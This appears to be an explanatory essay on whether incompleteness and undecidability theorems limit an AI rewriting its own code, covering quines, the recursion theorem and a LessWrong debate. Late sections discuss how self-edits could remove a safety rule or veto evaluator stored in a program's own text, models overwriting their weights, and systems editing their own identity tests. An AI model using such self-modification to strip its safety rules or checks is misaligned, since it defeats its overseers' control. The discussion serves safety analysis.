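# Do Gödel-style limits on self-reference constrain an AI that can rewrite its own code?

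## What do the incompleteness and undecidability theorems say?

In mathematical logic, the limitative theorems are results about what formal proof cannot establish and what programs cannot compute. Kurt Gödel published the first two, the incompleteness theorems, in 1931. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can answer certain questions about programs in every case, and in 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a theorem about when a system can prove that its own proofs are trustworthy.

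Most of the proofs rely on a statement or program that applies to itself, so people often read the theorems as limits on what any system can do with itself. Some conclude that an AI could not freely rewrite its own code. Judging whether that follows requires distinguishing between editing code and reasoning about it. An *edit* is a change that a program makes to its own stored text, whether or not any part of the program predicts the effect. *Reasoning about code* means proving or deciding what a program text will do when run. The exact wording of the theorems comes first, because it is hard to argue about how far they reach without it.

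### Formal systems

A formal system consists of a language with an exact grammar, a set of axioms, and rules of inference for deriving new statements from old ones. It is formal because a computer can check its proofs. A program goes through a proof line by line and checks that each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. To do this, the program must be able to recognise the axioms. A system whose axioms a program can recognise is called *computably axiomatised*. It can still have infinitely many axioms. For example, Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard system for the whole numbers, has an induction axiom for every formula in its language. ZFC, the standard system of set theory, is strong enough for all of ordinary mathematics.

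If a program can check proofs, a program can also list the theorems by going through every finite string of symbols, checking whether each is a proof, and printing the last line of each one that is. The theorems are therefore *computably enumerable*, meaning that some program lists them one by one. The list alone cannot show that a statement is not a theorem, because a statement that has not appeared, however long the program has run, may still appear later.

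A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *complete* if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language. An inconsistent system is trivially complete, because everything follows from a contradiction. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to show, by elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, that the main axiom systems of mathematics were both consistent and complete. Some systems are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives two examples: whole-number arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, which Presburger showed to be complete in 1929, and the arithmetic of the real numbers, which Tarski showed to be complete in 1948. Incompleteness arises once a system can handle both addition and multiplication of whole numbers, because such a system can express statements about text.

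### Coding and self-reference

Gödel's scheme encodes statements and proofs as numbers. In the version presented in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, every symbol has a code, such as 1 for "0" and 5 for "=". A string's number is the product of the first primes, in order, each raised to the code of the symbol in that position. The string "0=0" has symbol codes 1, 5, 1, so its number is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Factorising 2430 recovers the string. A proof is a sequence of statements, so applying the same method to their numbers encodes the proof as a single, enormous number.

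Properties of text then become properties of numbers. In this scheme the variables have the codes 2¹², 2¹⁴, 2¹⁶ and so on, so "is a variable" becomes the arithmetical property "equals 2 to the power 12 + 2y, for some y". The relation "p codes a proof of the statement coded by n" takes far longer to write out, but it is also arithmetical, because proof-checking is mechanical. Prov(n) means "some number codes a proof of the statement coded by n". Programs are also strings, and computers store them as numbers, so a program can take another program's text, or its own, as input.

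The next step is to get a sentence to refer to itself without the word "this". English can do it with quotation marks. Take a phrase and put its own quotation in front of it: "is English" is English. That is a true and rather dull sentence. Now do the same with a longer phrase:

"makes an unprovable sentence when put after its own quotation" makes an unprovable sentence when put after its own quotation.

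Following the instructions that come with the quoted phrase produces the sentence on the line above. So that sentence is true if and only if it is unprovable.

Arithmetic has a version of this, called the diagonal lemma. Let diag(n) be the result of taking the formula with code n, putting the number n in place of its variable, and computing the code of what comes out. This is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can express it. Now pick any property A that arithmetic can express. Let B(x) be the formula "diag(x) has property A", and let D be the sentence that results from putting B's own code number into B. D is true exactly when diag(code of B) has property A. But diag(code of B) is the code of D. For any system F with a little arithmetic in it, then, F proves

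D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ stands for D's code number.

The lemma guarantees that the two sides have the same truth value, but not that they have the same meaning. D is a statement about numbers. People often describe it as a sentence that says of itself that it has property A, which is helpful but claims more than the lemma proves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-reference, such a sentence is not strictly self-referential, though mathematically it behaves as if it were.

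### The first incompleteness theorem

If a formal system F is consistent, computably axiomatised, and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, then F's language contains a statement that F neither proves nor refutes. The seven axioms for successor, addition and multiplication known as Robinson arithmetic, or Q, are enough arithmetic for this.

For the proof, apply the diagonal lemma to the property "is not provable in F". The result is a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of F, for which F proves

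G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

Suppose F proves G. Then some number codes a proof of G, and F can verify by calculation that it does. F therefore proves Prov(⌜G⌝). From the equivalence, F also proves ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). That makes F inconsistent, contrary to assumption, so F does not prove G.

Suppose instead that F proves ¬G. Then F proves Prov(⌜G⌝), i.e. that some number codes a proof of G. No number does, and for each individual number, F can prove that it doesn't. A consistent system can prove that a number of some kind exists and also refute every individual candidate. Gödel called this condition ω-inconsistency, and his 1931 theorem assumed that F was free of it. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that plain consistency is enough if G is replaced with a slightly different sentence, roughly "for every proof of this sentence there is a proof of its negation with a smaller code".

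If F is consistent, G is true, since G holds exactly when F does not prove it. The slogan "true but unprovable" comes from this, but "unprovable" here means unprovable in F, because provability is always relative to a system. Adding G to F as a new axiom gives a larger system that proves G in one line. That system has a Gödel sentence of its own, and so does every later extension whose axioms a program can recognise, so nobody can complete arithmetic this way. The theorem rules out only a proof or refutation of G inside F, and it never supplies a statement that is unprovable in every system.

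### The second incompleteness theorem

F can also express its own consistency. Let ⊥ be some refutable statement, such as 0≠0, and let Con(F) be ¬Prov(⌜⊥⌝), the statement that F does not prove ⊥. Gödel's second theorem is that if F is consistent, computably axiomatised and contains enough arithmetic, F does not prove Con(F).

"Enough" requires more here than in the first theorem. A later chapter of *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states the requirement as three conditions on F's provability predicate. In these conditions, □A abbreviates Prov(⌜A⌝).

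- P1: if F proves A, then F proves □A.
- P2: F proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- P3: F proves □A → □□A.

PA meets all three, though verifying the third takes about a dozen pages. Q is too weak for the standard argument to work.

The proof from these conditions is short. By construction, F proves G → ¬□G, which is the same as G → (□G → ⊥). Applying P1 once and P2 twice gives □G → (□□G → □⊥). P3 supplies □G → □□G, so F proves □G → □⊥. The contrapositive is ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. Its left side is Con(F) and its right side is equivalent to G, so F proves Con(F) → G. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G. By the first theorem, no consistent F proves G, so no consistent F proves Con(F).

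A system's proof of its own consistency would be no evidence that it is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem matters more because it undermines Hilbert's plan to prove mathematics consistent using only a weaker, safer part of it. If ZFC cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, no weaker part of mathematics can either.

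Other systems can prove F's consistency even though F cannot. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using a principle of induction that extends beyond the whole numbers, up to an infinite ordinal called ε₀. PA cannot prove that principle, as the second theorem requires. A sceptic about PA may fairly find little reassurance in a proof that assumes more than PA does, but that complaint is about whether to trust the stronger assumptions. The second theorem also depends on how one writes the consistency statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, F does prove a "consistency" sentence built from Rosser's modified notion of proof, which does not satisfy the three conditions.

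Löb's theorem strengthens the second incompleteness theorem and matters a good deal for a program that tries to verify its replacement. A later section covers it.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. No program can do this correctly for every program and input, a result known as the halting theorem.

Suppose one did. Call it H: given the text of a program p and an input x, H always stops, and it correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". Using H as a component, write a new program q, which takes a program text p as input and proceeds as follows:

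1. Run H on the question of whether p halts when given its own text p as input.
2. If H outputs "halts", go into an endless loop.
3. If H outputs "runs forever", stop at once.

When q runs on its own text, it loops if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will loop. Either way H is wrong, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right. Every step of q except the call to H is trivial to write, so the false assumption is that such an H exists.

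Textbooks usually credit this standard proof to Turing. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the halting problem nor this argument in his 1936 paper. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and the word "halt" does not occur in the paper. He proved that no machine can decide whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol, a problem that is easily translated into the halting problem. The self-referential argument appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think a qualified credit to Turing is reasonable.

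A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no single always-halting program answers it correctly for every input. Only a question with infinitely many inputs can be undecidable. For a single program and input, either the program that prints "halts" or the program that prints "runs forever" is a correct decider. Finding out which one is correct may be easy or very hard, but the halting theorem doesn't apply to that question. (Logicians use the word differently when they call a Gödel sentence "undecidable in F", which describes one sentence and one system.) Running a program that halts will eventually show that it halts, but there is no general way to confirm that a program never will.

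The halting theorem also implies Gödel's. Suppose F is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, and that for every program and input it proves either "halts" or "does not halt". Then a program could decide halting by listing F's theorems until one of the two appeared. No program can decide halting, so for some program and input F proves neither. For any sound F with basic arithmetic, then, there is a program that runs forever although F never proves that it does. A stronger system may prove it, but there will be other programs for which that system proves neither statement.

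### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to a broad class of program properties. A property of programs is *behavioural* if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how its text is written. By the theorem, every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable.

"Ever outputs 1" is an example. Suppose a program D decided it. To find out whether a program a halts on input i, write a small program t that first runs a on i with the printing switched off, and then outputs 1. If a halts on i, t gets to its second step and outputs 1. If a runs forever, t never gets there. So t outputs 1 exactly when a halts on i, and giving t's text to D would answer the halting question without anyone having to run t. Since no program decides halting, D does not exist. Nothing here is special to the number 1. Replace "outputs 1" with "squares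 its input" or "does the same as this other program" and the same construction works. (If programs that never output anything already have the property, run the argument on its negation.)

Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as "is under 100 lines long". That property is not behavioural, because padding a short program with comments makes it long without changing what it computes. A program can decide it by counting lines. The theorem also does not apply to "outputs 1 within its first million steps", although that sounds like a question about behaviour, because a slow program and a fast one can compute the same thing and differ on it. A program can decide this property by running the candidate for a million steps.

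Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that always stops and is right about every program. Someone can still study one particular program and prove whether it ever outputs 1. Software verification tools work within this limit by checking programs that come in a restricted form or with a proof attached, or by rejecting some programs that are fine.

### From self-reference to self-improvement

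Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* builds on work by the mathematician William Lawvere to derive Gödel's first theorem, the halting theorem, the Liar paradox ("this sentence is false") and several others from one scheme. Yanofsky draws the lesson that "there will be trouble when things deal with their own properties". The halting theorem can be shown with a table that has a row for every program and a column for every program text used as input. Each cell records whether that program halts on that input. Flipping every entry on the diagonal, where each program meets its own text, produces a sequence that differs from each row in at least one place, so it is not a row of the table. If a halting decider existed, it would be possible to write a program whose row was exactly that sequence, so there can be no such decider.

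This standard reading is a good guide to the proofs but shakier as a general law. Plenty of self-reference is harmless (the phrase "is English" is English). Yanofsky also notes that changing at least one suitably chosen entry in every row works as well as flipping the diagonal, and he asks, without answering, whether self-reference really plays a role. The philosopher Stephen Yablo found a paradox in which no sentence seems to refer to itself. It consists of an infinite sequence of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue, though whether it is wholly free of self-reference is disputed. The trouble might be better described as assuming that a method gets every case of some property right, when a case can be built to come out opposite to the method's answer.

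Other writers read the halting proof as a limit on self-knowledge. Hamkins and Nenu quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says it formalises an old argument that perfect introspection is impossible, because if you could work out what you were going to do ten seconds from now, you could then do something else. They also quote Douglas Hofstadter, who takes the crux of Turing's work to be that we cannot fully understand ourselves. They observe that Turing's paper contains no such remarks. In Aaronson's example, you can still do something else, so your prediction cannot be infallible.

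From there it is a short step to software that improves itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, assembled a catalogue of obstacles to recursive self-improvement, by which he means software that gets better at getting better. Several have little to do with logic: physical limits on computation, bugs that pile up unnoticed over the generations, the difficulty of saying whether a new version that is better at chess and worse at poker counts as an improvement. The logical or quasi-logical ones are these:

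- *Rice's theorem.* A program that searches for a better version of itself has to test the candidates, and Yampolskiy takes the theorem to mean that it cannot test an arbitrary program for a property such as being very intelligent.
- *Löb's theorem.* A system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent, so it cannot verify in that way that a modified version still serves the original goal.
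- *The procrastination paradox.* If a change would be just as good later as now, a program that reasons its way to action may put the change off forever.
- *The regress of self-models.* A complete model of a system takes up all of its memory and leaves no room for the result. Any memory added to hold the result then needs modelling as well.
- *Algorithmic complexity.* A Turing machine cannot output a machine more complex than itself, where complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a thing.
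- *A proof by contradiction.* Let R be a program that cannot solve problem X. If R modifies its code and then solves X, R could solve X after all, which contradicts the assumption. So no modification helps.

These arguments vary widely in quality, and the last one fails. If "cannot solve X" means that R as currently written cannot solve X, there is no contradiction when a later version of R solves it. If it means that nothing R could ever turn itself into solves X, the argument is circular. The same reasoning would show that no student ever learns anything. The regress of self-models applies to a system that simulates its entire running state, which is much larger than its program text. The complexity bound applies to a machine working in isolation, and outside data can raise it.

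Yampolskiy's entry on Rice's theorem is the one people repeat, but it overstates the result. He writes that for any arbitrarily chosen program it is impossible to test for a non-trivial property. The theorem rules out a single test that works for all programs, but any given program may still be tested successfully. Yampolskiy partly concedes this a few lines later, when he allows that programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem. The theorem leaves open how much the lack of a universal test limits how well a self-improving program can test its code.

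More recent teaching material is more careful. In *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, Grigoryan (2026) concludes that rigorous self-improvement with self-verification is "not impossible but deeply constrained". His argument partly relies on treating a precisely described AI as a formal system that inherits Gödel's limits. That step needs some care, because the incompleteness theorems apply to the proof system a program uses, if it uses one, and a program that plays chess or writes emails is not proving theorems.

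Even on Grigoryan's account, the constraint applies to verification. Yampolskiy catalogues limits on improvement but treats plain self-modification as routine, giving the example of computer viruses that rewrite themselves to escape detection. Neither writer cites a theorem that forbids self-rewriting, and none of the theorems above forbids it, since they concern proofs inside one system or procedures that must be right in every case. They don't limit writing to memory either. The halting theorem is about Turing machines, which write to their own tapes as part of their normal operation.

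## Can these theorems stop a program from overwriting its own code?

A comment thread on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, contains both the claim that Gödel's theorem limits self-editing and the simplest reply to it. The thread is under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Fake Causality* (2007), a post mostly about phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists used to explain fire after the fact without predicting anything. In an aside, Yudkowsky regrets that humans can't rewrite their own code the way a properly designed AI could.

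One commenter, a newcomer working through Yudkowsky's essays, disagreed and wrote that people rewrite their own code all the time, because any change a brain makes to its own state that affects its later computation counts as a rewrite. The newcomer described computer code as a state of memory hardware that makes the computing hardware behave in a certain way, and said that a suitably designed machine can write code to its memory and then execute it. Someone replied that an advanced AI, unlike a human, could explicitly edit any part of its code. The newcomer then argued that complete control over one's own code, in the strict sense, would contradict Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

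Another commenter called this trivially false, asking how Gödel could stop an AI that is a bunch of zeros and ones from altering any subset of them. The newcomer replied that considerations like Gödel's don't stop an agent from making certain changes, but keep it from ever being in a state where it will make them. The newcomer said someone could and should prove this mathematically, but offered no proof. The objector then gave a counterexample, a simple program that overwrites its own code with an arbitrary value. The newcomer did not deny that such a program could exist, but asked whether it was an intelligent agent or "just a glorified printing press", and shifted to a different claim about which edits an intelligent agent is likely to make, which the next section discusses.

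### The argument in steps

The objector put the point in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A program's text is a string of bits in memory, in the same kind of cells as any other data.
2. A write instruction takes an address and a value, and the machine puts the value at the address. The address has to exist and be writable. Nobody has to have proved anything about the result.
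3. So for every text that fits in memory, with room left over for the instruction that writes it, some program overwrites itself with that text.
4. None of the theorems in the previous section makes any particular text unwritable, since they concern proofs and always-correct procedures.

A defender of the Gödelian claim would have to refute step 4, and it is hard to see how. The halting proof works by contradicting a prediction, and a write instruction is not a prediction. A write can ruin the program that makes it, but it can't be incorrect in the sense the proof requires.

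The newcomer also accepts most of the argument in their first comment. If code is a state of memory and a machine can write code to memory and run it, then steps 1 and 2 are already established.

### Three overwrites on a toy computer

A toy computer might have an 8-bit program area and some separate ordinary memory. It runs whatever is in the program area, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible program texts. Its block-write instruction fills the whole program area in a single step, then starts the new text from the beginning.

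In a constant write, the program copies 8 fixed bits from ordinary memory into the program area. If those bits are 10110010, then one step later the program's text is 10110010. The same method can write any of the other 255 strings, whether the new program is useful, crashes at once or runs forever. The constant must be stored somewhere, so the program and its data together take up more room than the text they write, which is why step 3 requires some spare room.

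In a random write, the program fills the area with 8 coin flips. Each of the 256 possible texts, including the one already there, has a 1 in 256 (2⁻⁸) chance of being written. For a program area of n bits, the chance is 2⁻ⁿ. A program of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so the chance of writing any particular text is about 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁸, which is above zero but negligible. The program also probably gets only one try, because the new text is unlikely to contain an instruction to try again.

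A program can wait until it comes across another program and then copy that program's text over its own. The original program doesn't have to describe or predict the text that replaces it, so the result can be far more complex than the original.

The random write and the copy also come from the LessWrong thread, as ways for an agent to end up with any possible program as its code. They differ from the constant write in what "any" means. For every text there is a program that writes it as a constant, but each of these programs writes only one text, whereas a single random writer can produce any text. A program with no random bits and no input can run in only one way, so in a sense it can't do anything except what it does. This limit applies to every deterministic machine, including one that never changes its own code, and is unrelated to Gödel's theorems.

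The theorems do limit edits that are specified by how programs behave. Consider the instruction "overwrite yourself with the text YES if program p halts, and with the text NO if p runs forever". Both edits are trivial to make, and for each p one of them is right. But no single program makes the right edit for every p, because it would then decide the halting problem. The obstacle is working out which text to write, and it would be the same if the program had to write the answer on paper.

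### How a program can get its own text

A program can overwrite its code with fixed text without using the old code, but an edit such as "replace line 12 and keep the rest" depends on the old code. In practice, a program can read its own memory or open its own source file. Without an outside source for the text, the program can't simply contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. A limit on self-reference might therefore seem to apply here.

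None of these theorems stops a program from overwriting its own code. According to lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College, a machine can construct its own code even if it isn't given the code at the start, and a standard undecidability proof relies on a machine using its own description inside its own program. The impossibility proofs therefore need programs that handle their own text, so they could hardly show that no such programs exist.

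A program that prints its own source code is called a *quine*, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* gives one in two lines of Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template, and the second fills it in and prints the result. In the template, `%r` marks where a quoted string goes, `\n` is a line break, and `%%` becomes a single `%`. The inserted string is the template itself, so the program prints its own two lines: `s = ` followed by the quoted template, then the print command. This is the same trick as in the previous section's English sentence, where a phrase followed its own quotation. The program uses the template twice, once as instructions and once as text to quote, so the template doesn't need to contain a copy of itself.

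Once the program has rebuilt its text, it doesn't have to print it. It can count the characters, or change a word and save the result. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, covers all such cases. Let f be any procedure that always halts and turns program texts into program texts. Then there is a program e that behaves exactly as the program f(e) does. With φₑ for the function that program e computes, this is

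φₑ ≃ φ_f(e).

To prove the theorem, for any program text u, let d(u) be the text of a program that takes an input x, runs u on the text u, treats the output as a program, and runs that program on x. Writing out d(u) is mechanical, even if running it would take forever. Now let v be a program that computes f(d(u)) from u, and let e be d(v). By the definition of d, running e on x means running v on the text v and then running the output on x. That output is f(d(v)), which is f(e), so e does to x whatever f(e) does.

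For a quine, let f(x) be the text of a program that prints x. Then e behaves like a program that prints e.

Ohio State University's *Recursion Theorem* (2018) derives a form of the theorem that is easier to apply to self-editing. For every always-halting procedure f with two inputs, there is a program n that, on input j, computes f(n, j). A programmer can therefore include the line "let n be my own text", because there must be a program that does the same thing without being given its text. If f(n, j) is "the text n with line 12 replaced by j", the theorem gives a program that takes a new line 12 and outputs its own text with that line in place. Course notes from the University of South Carolina use the same method to build a machine that accepts its own description and rejects every other input.

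### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

John von Neumann worked out a physical version of this in the late 1940s. He wanted to know how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself, when machines usually make things simpler than themselves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes his design, a hypothetical machine floating among a large supply of spare parts. It has a constructor A, which builds whatever a blueprint describes; a copier B, which duplicates blueprints without interpreting them; a controller C; and a blueprint of A, B and C together.

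To reproduce, C directs B to make two copies of the blueprint. A follows one copy to build a new A, B and C from loose parts. C then attaches the other copy and releases the new machine, which has everything it needs to reproduce in turn. The blueprint describes the machinery but needn't describe itself, because B copies it without interpreting it. The Python quine likewise uses its template twice, once as a plan and once as text to copy.

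The offspring need not be identical to the parent. If the parent has an extra module D that does some other job, and the blueprint includes it, the offspring inherit D. If a random change then alters the description of D, later generations inherit the change. Damage to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann believed that machines below some critical size can only make simpler machines, and that larger ones can make machines as complex as themselves or more so. Zhang and colleagues conjecture a similar threshold for AI systems that improve themselves. The design bears on overwriting because a finite machine can hold a complete plan of its own machinery and build a modified successor from it.

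Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to a program that simulates itself. Let f(x) be a procedure that simulates program x for at most T steps, where the limit T ensures that f halts. By the recursion theorem, some program does this to its own text. The simulation never reaches the end of the program's own run, because simulating a step takes at least one real step, so the actual run is already past step T when the simulation gets there. This limits how well a program can predict itself by simulation, but the program can still write anything once the simulation stops.

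### Can self-editing reach every program?

The main formal result in favour of unrestricted editing is Theorem A1 of Zhang and colleagues. It applies to programs in what they call standard form, which have a body and a stored description of that body. The body has three parts:

- The *kernel* is the machinery that does the editing.
- The *parameter block* names an evaluator V and a modifier M, and it holds the step limit T and a pointer to where execution starts.
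- The *payload* is free space for any data.

At each stage the program rebuilds its own text from the description and simulates it for up to T steps. V computes a verdict from the record of the simulation. M uses the verdict and the text to compute a new text, which runs at the next stage. V can act as a *gate*, a procedure that accepts or rejects proposed edits.

The theorem is that for any such program and any source code t, some finite series of these stages starts with the program and ends with t. Every program before the last one is still a working program in standard form. In the proof, V accepts everything and M treats the payload as a counter, replacing it at each stage with the next string in the order 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. When the payload eventually reaches t, a modifier that outputs t on every input replaces M and runs once.

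This construction uses very little of the machinery. The program simulates itself at every stage and ignores the result, and nothing checks whether t is any good. The counting is also unnecessary, because a modifier that always outputs t could do so at the first stage, without waiting for t to appear in the payload. Zhang and colleagues themselves observe that a single constant-output step can install any kernel. Theorem A1 is in effect a more formal version of the constant write on the toy computer. The count is finite, but it can be very long. Counting from an empty payload to the last 8-bit string takes 510 steps. For a text of 1,000 bytes, it could take around 2⁸⁰⁰¹ steps, and the theorem assumes unlimited memory.

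Taken literally, the theorem is too strong. Zhang and colleagues define a step as whatever the program's own stored V and M compute, so a standard-form program whose M returns the text unchanged can never become any other program. The proof avoids this problem by putting new operators into the parameter block, without explaining how the original program would come to have them. It does establish that for every text t, some choice of operators leads to t. That is enough to support the LessWrong objector's claim that no text is off limits to self-editing, because the claim doesn't require every program to be able to reach every text.

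### Replacing the part that does the editing

The toy computer's block write skipped over a practical difficulty. A program that overwrites itself one byte at a time will at some point overwrite the instructions that are doing the overwriting. If the new bytes don't happen to continue the job, the program breaks down halfway. Zhang and colleagues get round this with a three-step handoff:

1. *Install.* Write the new kernel into the payload, where it sits as inactive data.
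2. *Delegate.* Change the pointer in the parameter block so that the next stage starts at the new kernel.
3. *Rewrite.* With the new kernel now running, overwrite the old one.

The active kernel never overwrites itself. Some phones update their operating systems in much the same way, by installing the new version in a spare area, restarting from it and only later reusing the old space.

Zhang and colleagues state that the handoff works for every candidate kernel and that every program along the way is a working self-editor. That can't be right for a kernel of random bits, because the new kernel takes control after the second step and has to carry out the third. The protocol works if the new kernel works, but it doesn't check that the kernel works. A program can still install a broken kernel, but it won't be able to edit itself again afterward.

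### Does a self-editor need a description of itself?

Zhang and colleagues also argue in the other direction, that a finite system able to make any edit to itself must carry a description of itself and machinery to expand that description (Theorem A2). They assume *self-containment*, which means that nothing outside supplies the system with its own code, and *directedness*, which means that the system itself computes each edit from its current text and its inputs. Directedness excludes random damage and edits by outsiders.

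Even an edit that changes nothing requires the system to output its whole text, because the successor's text is identical to its own. A finite text can't contain a literal copy of itself as a proper part, since the part is shorter than the whole. The system must therefore store a description of its body and expand it, as a quine does.

The weak point is the first step. In their model, every edit means computing a complete new text and then starting it, so the system does have to output everything. On an ordinary computer, a program can overwrite byte 17 in place and leave the other bytes alone, without ever having read them. An edit that changes nothing takes no work. Zhang and colleagues mention in-place editing when they discuss the kernel, but their proof of Theorem A2 doesn't deal with it.

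A program that reads its own file from disk is another awkward case. A few lines of Python can open the file they came from, change a word and save it, so that the next run uses the new text. The program contains no quine or stored description, and it computed the edit itself. Zhang and colleagues anticipate such cases and exclude them by requiring self-containment. Here the environment supplies the program's code, so on their view the modification depends on external scaffolding and is not autonomous.

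They can define autonomy that way, but it makes the theorem much less interesting. Every program depends on something outside itself, and even a quine needs a machine to run it. It is unclear why relying on a disk should rule out autonomy if relying on a processor does not. Reading the file also has an advantage over using a stored description, because the file is the text that will run next, provided nothing else changes it first. A stored description is accurate only if every edit to the body also updated the description.

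The definition of "complete directed self-modification" is also a problem. It requires that the system can write any content to any region of its text and still have the same ability afterwards. A system that fills its editing region with zeros loses that ability, so no system meets the definition as written. A weaker version, limited to edits that leave the editing machinery working, would avoid this. The argument would then support the narrower conclusion that a program needs something like a quine if it has no other source for its text and has to output each successor in full.

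### What does restrict writing

The ordinary limits on a program's ability to edit its own code are physical or administrative. The new code must fit in the available memory. Operating systems commonly mark the memory that holds running code as read-only, so trying to write there causes an error, and they use permissions to control which files a program can change. No instruction can change the bits in a read-only memory chip, and a program can't rewire its processor with a write instruction.

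Large language models mostly face limits of this kind. Their behaviour depends on their weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models can access or control their own weights, and note that the weights are vastly larger than the amount of text a model can take in at once. But weights, like program code, are stored bits. If an operator gave a model a tool with write access to the file that holds them, the model could overwrite them, whether or not the change was an improvement.

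Zhang and colleagues infer from Theorem A1 that if a safety rule is part of the program's own text, some series of edits removes it. The same is true of an evaluator meant to veto such edits, because it is also part of the text. They conclude that preserving a rule unconditionally requires a boundary outside the program, where the program has no write access.

Storing a rule in writable memory does not protect it, but a program will still keep the rule forever without outside help if its modifier never changes the rule or itself. Someone would have to examine the particular program to be sure that its modifier behaves this way. If a mechanism outside the program's write access both stores and enforces the rule, the rule stays in force whatever edits the program makes.

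## If every edit is possible, which edits will an agent make?

In the comment thread, the newcomer fell back on the claim that considerations like Gödel's don't rule out any edit, but do keep an agent from reaching the states in which it would make certain edits. An agent here is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal, and those actions can include editing its own code.

### The typicality argument

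The supporting argument is about agents that keep working. Most strings of bits aren't working programs, so an agent that overwrites itself with random bits almost certainly destroys itself. To have a decent chance of still running after its next edit, an agent must heavily favour some strings over others. The newcomer concluded that only a tiny fraction of possible programs have any real chance of coming next.

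Suppose an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, and an observer has 20 bits of uncertainty about what the next text will be. If that uncertainty is spread evenly, about a million (2²⁰) of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰¹) possible texts are live options. This count depends on the even spread. An agent that keeps its present text 98% of the time, and otherwise writes 1,000 random bits, also leaves about 20 bits of uncertainty, but it has only one live option, even though every text has a nonzero probability.

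The newcomer believed that a formula could bound the size of the fraction, but hadn't derived one, and called the claim little more than professional intuition. A weak version is easy to prove. Let W be the number of n-bit texts that leave the agent working, and s the probability that its next text is one of them. The uncertainty about the next text, H, consists of the uncertainty about whether the text works, written h(s) and never more than 1 bit, plus the remaining uncertainty about which text it is. This gives

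H ≤ h(s) + s·log₂W + (1 − s)·n.

Suppose n = 1,000, one text in 2¹⁰⁰ works, and the agent survives its edits 99% of the time. The bound is then about 901 bits. An even spread over 2⁹⁰¹ texts would cover only one in 2⁹⁹ of the total, so the newcomer was right that the fraction is tiny. But 2⁹⁰¹ is far more programs than anyone could list, and narrowing them to a million takes preferences much more specific than staying operational. The bound also applies to one edit at a time. If each edit brings in 20 fresh bits from coin flips or outside data, fifty edits bring in 1,000.

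None of this involves incompleteness. The bound doesn't depend on proofs or self-reference, and it would also hold for a program that picked its next version from a menu. When pressed, the newcomer said that Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent anything specific and that the reasons were information-theoretic, which more or less abandons the original claim.

The objector also asked why an intelligent agent couldn't have overwriting itself as its only goal, since an AI needn't value survival. The newcomer thought such an agent wouldn't be viable, because intelligence takes a lot of resources and is worth having only if more of it keeps helping the agent pursue its goal. That is true of curiosity but not of a goal that a single act fulfils. This is an argument about selection, meaning which agents people would build and which would last. It may well explain why such agents would be rare. But an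 engineer could still give that goal to an already capable system, which would only have to run once.

### The rotating agent

Another commenter doubted that "surviving" has a definite meaning for a program that edits itself, because every edit replaces one program with another. The commenter imagined an agent that lists every agent similar enough to count as itself, then switches to the next one on the list every 24 hours, eventually taking every form on it.

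The newcomer replied that no program can compute that list. If "similar" means behaving identically on every input, this is right. Listing every equivalent program in order would amount to recognising them all, which Rice's theorem rules out. (With a cap on length the list is finite, so some program does print it, though finding out which one may be hopeless.)

Under other definitions the reply fails. If "similar" means differing from the original text in at most three bits, a 1,000-bit agent has 166,667,501 versions, and a short program can list them all. Rotating through them at one a day would take about 456,000 years. This is a poor definition, because many of the versions would probably crash, but "gives the same answers to these 500 questions within a million steps" is also computable. Even under the strict definition, the agent could search through proofs in some formal system and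 switch to each program it can prove equivalent to itself. It would miss equivalent programs for which the system has no proof. But it would find new ones for as long as it had enough memory, because adding idle instructions to a program always produces another equivalent program.

The commenter who proposed the example noticed that the 24-hour rotation never changes. If the agent edited that out, it would stay in its current form permanently. Someone else added that the list has to stay fixed too. If the agent recomputed the list from each new form, it would move through a much larger set of agents. With the three-bit definition, 334 recomputations would be enough to change every bit of the original.

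### What makes a successor the same agent?

Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that a system's identity across edits always depends on something the edits don't change. For ordinary software, this is something external, such as version control, deployment systems or institutional records. Identity becomes a problem when a system can also edit the tests it would use to recognise a later version as itself.

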